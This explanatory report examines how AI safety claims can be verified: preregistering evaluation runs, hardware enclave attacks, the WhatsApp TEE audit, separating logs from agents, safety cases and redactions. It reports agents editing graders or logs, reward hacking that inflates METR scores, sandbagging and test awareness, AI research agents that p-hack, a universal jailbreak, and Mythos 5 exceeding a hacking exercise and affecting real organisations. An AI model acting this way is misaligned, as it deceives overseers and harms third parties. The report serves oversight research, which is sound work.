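LMArena also denied that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had submitted models to the site. They disclosed this, and the number of variants they reported doesn't depend on who was at fault.

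Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The site, now called Arena, has not adopted either rule. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, developers may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes. The new votes should remove most of any gain that came from chance, but readers don't learn how many variants the developer tried.

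A developer can also choose a different model for each test. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said Llama 4's published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could be authentic even if no single model achieved them all. A developer could similarly test one variant for refusals and a more permissive one for helpfulness. Printing the model snapshot's hash beside every score would reveal that the models differed. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls the Llama 4 case a warning signal, but concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

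### Choices that leave no trace

Researchers can select results without intending to mislead anyone. They might try a prompt, dislike the replies for a sensible reason and change the wording, then repeat this until the result looks right. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number someone has just seen. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers.

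The models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse, depending on the version. A researcher could even pick three models from different companies that all gave the desired result and present their agreement as a sign that the finding was robust.

System cards give readers little protection against selective reporting. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, found that recent cards from some of the largest developers give very limited information about why the developers chose their tests, or whether they ran others and left them out. Releasing the code and transcripts of the published test would not fill this gap. As Vaccaro points out, open code lets others repeat what the researchers reported, but it doesn't show what they tried and abandoned.

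### Registering runs before they start

Medicine has long faced the same problem, because drug companies have a motive to hide trials that go badly. Its main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry that opened in 2000, now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted the practice later, after a large project repeated published studies and got statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Preregistered studies in these fields tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which suggests the practice reduces selection.

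For the developer with 27 variants, an entry in a public registry might look like this:

```
registered:   1 September 2026, 08:00
run:          17
snapshot:     sha256 9a3e...
prompts:      sha256 8c1f...
grader:       sha256 05ea...
exclusions:   retry a crashed run once, then count it as a failure
result due:   3 September 2026
```

If the developer registered all 27 runs and published one result, anyone could see that 26 were missing. If it published all 27 results, readers could calculate the average, which would be close to 90%. The entry also fixes the grader and how crashed runs are treated in advance, so the developer can't choose the more flattering rule after seeing the scores. A transparency log could hold the entries.

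The developer should also register how it will interpret the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Advance registration would make it harder for a developer to raise a risk threshold after its model had crossed it.

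Few evaluators have adopted preregistration. The database behind Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistration, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some preregistrations may exist that aren't linked there, but readers would have trouble finding them.

Plans also change for good reasons, so a registry has to allow amendments. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, a preregistered audit from November 2026, logged 147 amendments to its plan. Its researchers stopped four defective launches and kept every negative result. The record is candid, but a reader would have to check many amendments to find out whether they favoured one outcome.

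### What registration would miss

A developer with its own computers could run all 27 tests privately, pick the one with the best result and then register a single "new" run with the same prompts and random seed. The registry would show one plan and one result. Some economists therefore doubt that preregistration has much value for AI experiments, which can cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages people from searching for a good result. In her template, researchers are asked to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can lie, but signing a false statement is riskier than saying nothing, especially if an employee or a leaked log could later prove it false.

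*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a way to prevent rehearsal. Researchers who use a language model to analyse data would register their whole method, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They couldn't tune the method to that model because it isn't available when they register.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether an analysis set-up that produces a false finding with one model does so again with the next. They used 20 models, 11 set-ups and two tasks with known answers. In one task, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the true figure was presumably zero. The next model did not repeat the false finding in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other, which compared the calories in two days of food diaries. In a preregistered test of their own method,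 six of seven misleading set-ups failed on the next model.

The threshold for a false finding in the diary task was low, which probably inflates the task's figure. A set-up counted as misleading if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 sampled pairs. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time and would usually miss it on the next attempt.

A developer can't use this method unchanged, because its safety claim is about a particular model. But the developer could register the test before it finishes training that model, which would rule out rehearsing on the final version, though not on earlier ones.

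A stronger defence is for an outside evaluator to keep the prompts. The developer then can't run the test without the evaluator, so the evaluator can count the attempts and publish the total. The developer can still choose an easy test or tune its model on similar prompts.

### Attacks on enclaves

If the evaluator keeps the prompts secret, the test may have to run in an enclave. An enclave is supposed to keep its data private and its memory intact, and to sign only truthful reports about its software. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke these guarantees on widely used chips. All three use a small device placed between the computer's memory and its processor, so the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

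The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM let an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents, which broke the guarantee that memory stays intact. The attack worked on machines with Intel or AMD enclaves and DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, researchers used another attack, WireTap, to extract an Intel machine's secret key for signing attestations while the machine still counted as fully trusted, so attest

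ations were no longer guaranteed to be truthful.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, first announced in October 2025, on the newer DDR5 memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. With a key from a fully up-to-date Intel machine, the researchers could sign reports for software that had no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. On AMD machines, they extracted secret keys from a program inside the enclave, which broke the guarantee of privacy. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. The machine's owner usually has that already.

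The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Both companies had responded similarly to Battering RAM, although Intel added that memory encryption on some of its processors can provide extra protection. SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix the Battering RAM vulnerability.

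This position makes sense for a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company and trusts the company to guard the building, but it is much less reassuring when the company being tested owns the building. A dishonest developer with a stolen key could invent the result of the refusal test, sign a report for it and satisfy a remote verifier. The double-blind test of Gemini had this weakness because it ran on Google's own cloud. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the test, but the chips alone could not have ruled out tampering.

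Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a physically secure place, or accepting reports only from a list of approved processors. For a safety test, a neutral organisation could host the machine. The developer would then have to trust the host not to attack the enclave and steal the model's weights.

### The WhatsApp audit

An enclave can also fail because of mistakes in the software around it. Meta's WhatsApp runs AI features such as message summaries in enclaves so that Meta can't read the messages. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes four in detail.

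The attestation did not cover some settings that the system loaded after measuring the software, or data that describes the computer's hardware. Someone at Meta or in control of the host machine could have used either gap to change how the enclave behaved while its report remained valid. The system also accepted the firmware's own statement about which security updates it had, instead of checking AMD's signed certificate. Its reports contained no fresh random number from the user, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused that enclave's report indefinitely.

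Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta built the system, not from fundamental flaws in enclaves, but it expects other systems to have them too.

Evaluation software has many settings and could easily load some of them after the enclave has measured the test program. If it loads the time limit this way, someone could shorten the limit so that long harmful answers never finish, and the signed report would look the same. The obvious remedy is to include every setting in the measurement.

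*EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues) goes further by adding each outside input to a running hash while the program runs. This increased the training time of a small version of GPT-2 by only 0.47%. However, the verifier has to know all the inputs to calculate the expected hash, and in a double-blind test neither side knows them all. EXIA also doesn't protect against physical attacks.

### Keeping logs away from AI agents

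AI agents now write and run much of the code for evaluations, and some agents have interfered with the records or graders of their own work. An agent can do this without planning to deceive anyone. If its task is to make a test pass and it can write to the file that contains the score, it can complete the task by changing the file.

A log is good evidence only if the agent it describes could not have altered it. When an agent can write to its own log, a reader can't distinguish an unaltered log from an edited one, so even an unaltered log loses much of its value as evidence. Hashing or signing the log at the end doesn't help, because the agent may have edited it by then.

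The recorder should therefore run on a separate machine, or at least with permissions that the agent lacks. It can copy each message as it passes between the model and its tools, and regularly send a hash to an outside transparency log. EXIA gives its recorder higher privileges than the program it monitors, so the record survives even if an attacker takes over the program. The grader should also be protected from the agent by starting after the agent has stopped and working from a copy of the results that the agent can't reach.

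Separation doesn't stop an agent that writes the harness from building in a lenient grading rule or a convenient exclusion. If it does, even a secure log will accurately record a bad test. Someone other than that agent has to review the code and freeze its version before the run. The agent's summary can't replace the log either, as the unreliable claims of success in the RECLAIM experiment showed.

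Agents also make selection easier, because they can try hundreds of set-ups overnight. Thomas and colleagues cite two studies which found that AI research systems often p-hack without being told to, meaning that they try different analyses until one gives a desirable result. Outsiders usually can't count the attempts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 24 systems that automate parts of research, 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

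A developer could address this by letting the agent access the tested model only through one service. The service would register every run before starting it and log the outcome, including crashes and abandoned attempts. The agent could still try hundreds of set-ups, but it couldn't leave any out of the count.

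## Does a complete chain show that a safety claim is true?

If a developer registers every run, keeps its agents away from the logs and publishes everything, readers can check each link from the training data to the percentage in the system card. The last link, from the percentage to the safety claim, is an argument. A program can confirm that 4,930 refusals out of 5,000 is 98.6%, but careful readers of the same records can disagree about whether that rate makes a model acceptably safe. The answer depends on what the test measured, what it left out and how much risk people will accept.

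### One set of runs, two answers

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. In the case from OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4's horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers removed the successes that came from exploiting the tests.

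The records were intact. The scoring program had logged a pass whenever the model met the scoring criteria, and a hash or signature on those logs would have matched. Only the transcripts showed how the model had passed, which can change the result. If a model passes 10 of 20 tasks that take people 13 hours, but reviewers find that it cheated on four of those 10, its success rate without cheating is 30%. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then shorter than 13 hours.

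Someone still has to decide how to count a run in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. But the lower one may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. A developer arguing that its model can't yet carry out long, dangerous projects would prefer the lower figure, but would have trouble using the same transcripts to argue that the model is honest.

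Even an agreed figure is easy to overstate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

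### When a model recognises the test

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, can undermine any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for it by giving the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to make it unlearn what it knew. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task, which looks like good evidence that it doesn't sandbag.

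Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples that threatened a negative consequence for high scores, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The threat had apparently revealed the test. A model willing to sandbag might well answer honestly if it suspected it was being tested for sandbagging.

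The result still has some value, because with scores this high the model must also have answered correctly in nearly all the samples without clear signs of test awareness. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and nobody knows how many of those samples this happened in. A more secure log wouldn't help, because the missing information was never in the text.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for such awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. These figures aren't comparable with Apollo's, which came from written reasoning.

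cheema's main complaint is that the system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The size of the effect could vary enormously. Suppose the audit found misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and awareness suppressed all of it in the affected 43%. If the two groups of transcripts were otherwise alike, the rate without awareness would be 1% divided by 0.57, or about 1.8%. That is a modest correction. But if the model mostly recognised the scenarios that would have tempted it most, the true rate could be many times higher.

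### From a score to a danger

Researchers in other sciences face the same gap between a measurement and a conclusion. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) draws on her training as a biochemist to give an example. If an experiment measures only the amount of a protein and finds less of it in treated cells, the treatment may have slowed its production, or the cells may be breaking it down faster. Likewise, she writes, a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

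Safety claims usually run in the opposite direction, from a low score to the absence of a danger. The argument then has this form:

```
If the model could cause the harm, it could pass the test.
The model cannot pass the test.
Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.
```

A provenance chain can support only the second line, and it shows only that the model did not pass the test, which is weaker than showing that it cannot pass. The first line is false if there is any way to cause the harm without the tested skill. In Batalis' example, a model that failed to spot planted errors might still give good advice on a failed experiment, perhaps by asking the user the right questions.

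The direction of the claim also determines which faults in a test matter most. Reward hacking and contamination (where the answers were in the training data or the model could look them up) raise the score and make a model seem more capable than it is. Refusals, sandbagging and impossible tasks lower the score, so they can make a dangerous model look harmless.

A claim that safeguards work depends on how hard testers tried to break them. OpenAI describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers used Codex to build a harness that reapplied the pattern over many turns. A test with only plain prompts would not have shown whether the safeguards could resist this kind of attack. OpenAI adds that testers can also overdo it by giving the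 attacker a larger budget than any real attacker would have.

OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, which are among the broadest in recent system cards.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts the whole argument on paper, splitting the broad claim until each part is narrow enough for some piece of evidence to support. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have long used such documents. For the invented refusal test, a very small one might look like this:

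```
Claim: criminals cannot get useful help from the model

  1. The prompts resemble criminals' requests    judgement
  2. The model refused 98.6% of the prompts      runs
  3. The grader rarely misses harmful help       regraded sample
  4. Users get the model that was tested         attestation
  5. A failure rate of 1.4% is low enough        judgement
```

Signed logs, enclaves and outside regrading can support lines 2, 3 and 4. But in the version of the example where every prompt states its harmful purpose openly, line 1 is false, and the claim fails however good the records are. A safety case gets the developer to write line 1 down, which it might not have done otherwise, so a critic can see which line to challenge.

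The format can also make a weak argument look rigorous. Splitting a guess into five numbered guesses adds no evidence, and the developer decides which lines to include. Long chains are less reliable than they seem. If the five lines are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

Anthropic's risk reports follow this pattern. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues tried out the format on the models the company had deployed by that summer. They concluded that the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the pilot with an internal review and a review by METR.

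### Claim 3 of the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's latest risk report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to release Model 2. Claim 3 in the argument about misalignment is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the definition of each of those words. A model is misaligned in a context if it performs a computation that could influence its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's constitution for the model. The misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping from the company's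 computers. It is pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, and unknown if Anthropic has no good reason to think it exists.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four sub-claims. For each one, the table separates what is based on runs or other observations from what is based on judgement.

| Sub-claim | Strength | Observed | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Earlier models | Unlikely | Anthropic saw no severe pervasive misalignment in them | The new models are similar, and Anthropic would have noticed a problem |
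| 3.2 Deliberately bad training | Somewhat unlikely | Models that Anthropic trained to misbehave did so visibly | Ordinary training would not produce misalignment on that scale |
| 3.3 The training of these models | Somewhat unlikely | Their behaviour during training | Misalignment would have shown up before release |
| 3.4 The alignment assessment | Unlikely | Test results for these models | Awareness of being tested weakens the results only partly |

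The public report is redacted, so readers can't always trace even the observed part to its source. thezvi found 3.2 and 3.3 especially hard to evaluate as an outsider. Anthropic said in its April 2026 risk update that its technical staff and some outside reviewers could read the redacted text, and that it would ask the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Everyone else has to rely on those reviewers for the hidden passages.

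None of the four sub-claims is as strong as Claim 3 itself. The argument for Claim 3 depends on several moderately good reasons adding up to a very good one, which works only if they are unlikely to fail together. If each of four checks would independently miss a misaligned model 30% of the time, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If there is also a 10% chance that the model is good enough at hiding to defeat all four checks at once, the chance that they all miss it rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, which is 13 times as high.

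Much therefore depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. The evidence includes tests in which the models did badly at reasoning without showing it and at disguising their actions. But a model that was very good at hiding could do badly on these tests on purpose. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, according to thezvi, and the first limitation it lists for the whole argument is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

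thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice a problem, because it overlooked its models' attacks on real organisations until events at OpenAI prompted a review. That is a fair objection to the company's monitoring in general. It counts for less against Claim 3, because the first review found only six such runs among about 141,000, and pervasive misalignment should be much easier to spot. thezvi ends up agreeing with Claim 3 despite finding some of the arguments for it weak.

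The final rating was also a judgement. According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims implied that the risk from the routes it considered was very low, but the company called it "low" to allow for more uncertainty. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating, but no formula determines whether a handful of incidents justifies raising it by one step.

### Evidence that nobody has weighed yet

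A claim can also go out of date while its chain stays complete. Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and which misalignment is known depends on which transcripts Anthropic has examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of a hacking exercise in which UK AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of the runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

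The institute published its account on 4 August. Anthropic released the Risk Report later that month without having reviewed the transcripts, as it acknowledged in its argument for Claim 2. A reader who followed every link behind the claim would have found sound records but missed some of the most relevant evidence, which wasn't yet part of the chain. A safety case therefore needs a date and a rule for what new evidence would reopen it.

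Reviewers can also reach different conclusions from largely the same material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Anthropic had judged that those models had not crossed its early warning threshold for automated AI research, but METR considered it plausible that they had. The threshold had changed since the previous risk report. Full access to the records can't settle a dispute about where a threshold should be or how to apply it.

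The value of a review still depends on what the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal text of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Reviewers who see only a report's text can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't check whether a transcript supports the report's description of it.

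### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. They identify three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks dangerous abilities:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
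- A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the dangerous ones.
- The evaluators drew out the model's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Experts can study what criminals would try, and evaluators can have more access than any criminal would, for example to a version of the model without safety training. The assumptions are much harder to defend for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might find a route to harm that no person has considered, or one that doesn't require the skills being tested. Evaluators would also have to find the limit of its abilities, even if it was trying to hide them.

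Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. To do this, they must also assume that certain warning abilities always appear before the dangerous ones, and that the gap is long enough to run a test and stop in time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption at present, because researchers can't reliably predict the order or speed at which abilities emerge.

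Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their list of assumptions, unless publishing it would give criminals new ideas, and outside experts to review it. Regulators could then halt development if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe that several of them can't currently meet that standard, a strict regulator who agreed would have to stop the most advanced work now. People who oppose a halt will reject that part of the proposal, but they could still accept the duty to declare assumptions, which takes little effort and lets readers see which inferences the developer is making.

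Anthropic's Risk Report does some of this already. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which is close to the assumption that evaluators have thought of every route to harm. The limitations include the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale. Because Anthropic wrote Claim 7 down, thezvi could attack it directly. He argues that good defences on eight routes the company had prepared for are little evidence about a ninth it hadn't expected. But authors can't list assumptions they haven't noticed, and Barnett and Thiergart describe their own list as incomplete.

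### Trust in the verification itself

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) apply a similar criticism to the tools for verifying AI systems. They agree that these tools address a real problem, since developers in a race have reasons to exaggerate how well their systems work or how responsibly they built them, and outsiders have little of the access they would need to check.

Paris and colleagues object to how the tools turn a question of governance into one a computer can answer. That step requires assumptions that they argue the researchers share but have not examined. They conclude that existing approaches contain systematic fallacies, that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and that people will trust the process more than it deserves.

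The public wants to know whether a model is safe, but enclaves and proofs confirm only narrower facts. A developer could pass these checks without faking anything, even after choosing an easy test, publishing the best of 27 variants, or weakening a filter that the proof doesn't cover.

People who build these systems can fairly reply that many of them claim less than their critics fear. South and colleagues, who developed proofs of test results, warned that a score on an unknown test is meaningless by itself, and Choi and colleagues conceded that their method would miss modest amounts of hidden training data. Verification also stops a developer from inventing a score, so a dishonest one would have to mislead through its choice of test or its wording, and outsiders can examine both if the developer publishes them. Without verification, the same assumptions would be in doubt, and the numbers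 might be false as well.

This reply is convincing about the tools but less so about the trust people place in them. Few readers of a system card will look up the limitations section of a cryptography paper, and a badge marked "verified" can lead them to believe the whole claim. Paris and colleagues want the field to combine technical checks with non-technical ones and to draw on more disciplines. A modest start would be to attach the badge to a single line of the safety case. In the refusal test, it would appear beside "the model refused 98.6% of the prompts". The line about whether those prompts resemble criminals' requests would name the person who made that judgement.

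## Why is so little of the chain published, and what could change that?

Developers already hold most of the records behind their safety claims, and free software can log, hash and sign them. They publish few of these records because some contain trade secrets or dangerous instructions, and because publishing can spoil a test and takes staff time. Incompatible formats and fear of legal trouble are further obstacles. Each reason applies to only part of the chain, so a developer with a good reason to withhold one record could often still publish the others.

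### Trade secrets

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

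*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of the same report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

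Anthropic's public statement was defensible because its best estimate was below two. But a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3, and would not have known that a small error in the estimate could put the true figure above two. Readers would have learned much more from the estimate and its uncertainty, and it is hard to see how a rival could have used them to train a better model.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the methods behind the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. People who worry about a race between AI companies also have a reason to want these methods kept secret, since publishing them could speed up the race.

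Trade secrets explain gaps in the training records much better than gaps in the evaluation records. In the invented refusal test, a competitor would gain almost nothing from learning the temperature, the time limit or the number of crashed runs. Yet Reuel and colleagues found that about 94% of the score records they examined lacked a temperature.

The best remedy so far is to tell readers what a redaction hides and how much it matters. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the hidden material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions,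 except where the report noted otherwise. Readers who compare the two statements can tell that the later assessment requires much more trust.

Outside reviewers also have to convince companies that they can keep secrets. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the company but limits how many of METR's own staff can check the work.

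### Hazardous content in transcripts

A successful attack on a model's safeguards can produce a transcript with working instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that one reason for not sharing everything publicly is that some information is useful to malicious actors.

In the refusal test, a developer might compromise by publishing the 4,930 transcripts that the grader marked as refusals and withholding the 70 failures. But some of the published transcripts may contain harmful answers that the grader missed. If the developer screened them again and removed any dangerous ones, it would be removing the grading errors that outsiders needed to find.

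An outsider who is allowed to read everything can solve this problem by drawing a random sample before any screening, regrading it and publishing the error rate. The developer could still publish the grader's instructions, the number of failures of each type and a few harmless examples. The STREAM standard similarly gives credit for sensitive details that a third party has vouched for.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of an auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It also suggests that an AI system could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. That would add a link to the chain, because readers would need to know which model wrote the summary, what material it was given and how often it made mistakes.

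### Tests that publication would spoil

Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that this contamination inflates scores more as the amount of contamination and the size of the model increase, so the problem could get worse as models grow.

A company's promise not to store prompts reduces the risk, but outsiders can't confirm that the company has kept that promise. The double-blind test of Gemini was an attempt to replace such promises with an enclave. For its own tests, a developer could more easily publish a hash of the whole prompt set immediately and release the prompts when it retires the test.

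A developer could also publish a random 500 of the 5,000 prompts and keep the rest private. Readers could then judge how hard the test was and later check whether new models had been trained on the published prompts. A new model that failed on 1.4% of the hidden prompts should fail on about seven of the published ones. If it failed on none, which would happen by luck less than one time in a thousand, readers would have good reason to suspect that it had been trained on them.

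This works less well for small tests. A set of 33 questions about biological weapons is too small to give up a tenth, and publishing even one question might reveal what the evaluators consider dangerous.

### Staff time and fast releases

Trask and colleagues found in the double-blind pilot that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing cost.

Deeper reviews take more time than release schedules allow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 28 weeks of work for one person on a single question at one company. By comparison, Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

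The best answer is to do the slow work once instead of before every release. A developer and an outside tester could sign a standing agreement that sets out who may see what, how to settle disputes over redactions, and when to publish the results. The developer could also set up its harness to log and hash every run automatically. The NASA team's experience with climate figures suggests that keeping records this way would take much less work than reconstructing them afterwards.

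Trask and colleagues hope that standard software will eventually reduce the human work to almost nothing, and compare this goal to the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. The padlock meant only that the connection was encrypted, but many people thought it meant the website was trustworthy, which is partly why Google replaced the icon in Chrome in 2023. An automatic mark on a safety score could mislead people in the same way.

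### Incompatible formats

Batzner and colleagues had to combine results from 31 formats to build their database, and converting logs can introduce errors. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A shared file format solves the conversion problem but not the harder problem of inconsistent methods, because two laboratories can fill in the same fields and still have used different harnesses.

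The US standards agency, NIST, has tried to standardise the methods. In January 2026 it released a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The guide covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It encourages evaluators to share the details of their tests, measure the uncertainty in their scores and limit their claims to what the results can support.

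That last recommendation covers the link between a score and the sentence describing it, which file formats leave out. A developer that followed it would write "the model refused 98.6% of openly harmful requests in this set-up" instead of "the model refuses harmful requests".

NIST's guidance is voluntary, however, and covers only automated benchmarks. Many of the most important claims in system cards rest on other evidence, such as attacks by human testers, simulated tasks for agents and reviews of how the company's own staff use a model. A government department or a large customer could still make following the guidance a condition of a contract.

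### Legal exposure and the FTC investigation

A company's lawyers may see every published transcript as possible evidence in a future lawsuit. The more precisely a developer describes its tests, the easier it is for an opponent to prove one of its statements wrong.

An investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has made this concern more pressing. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers their technology may pose to consumers, but declined to comment further. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays reports by CBS News and ABC News that the agency began the investigation in the summer,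 is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, and plans to request information from METR too.

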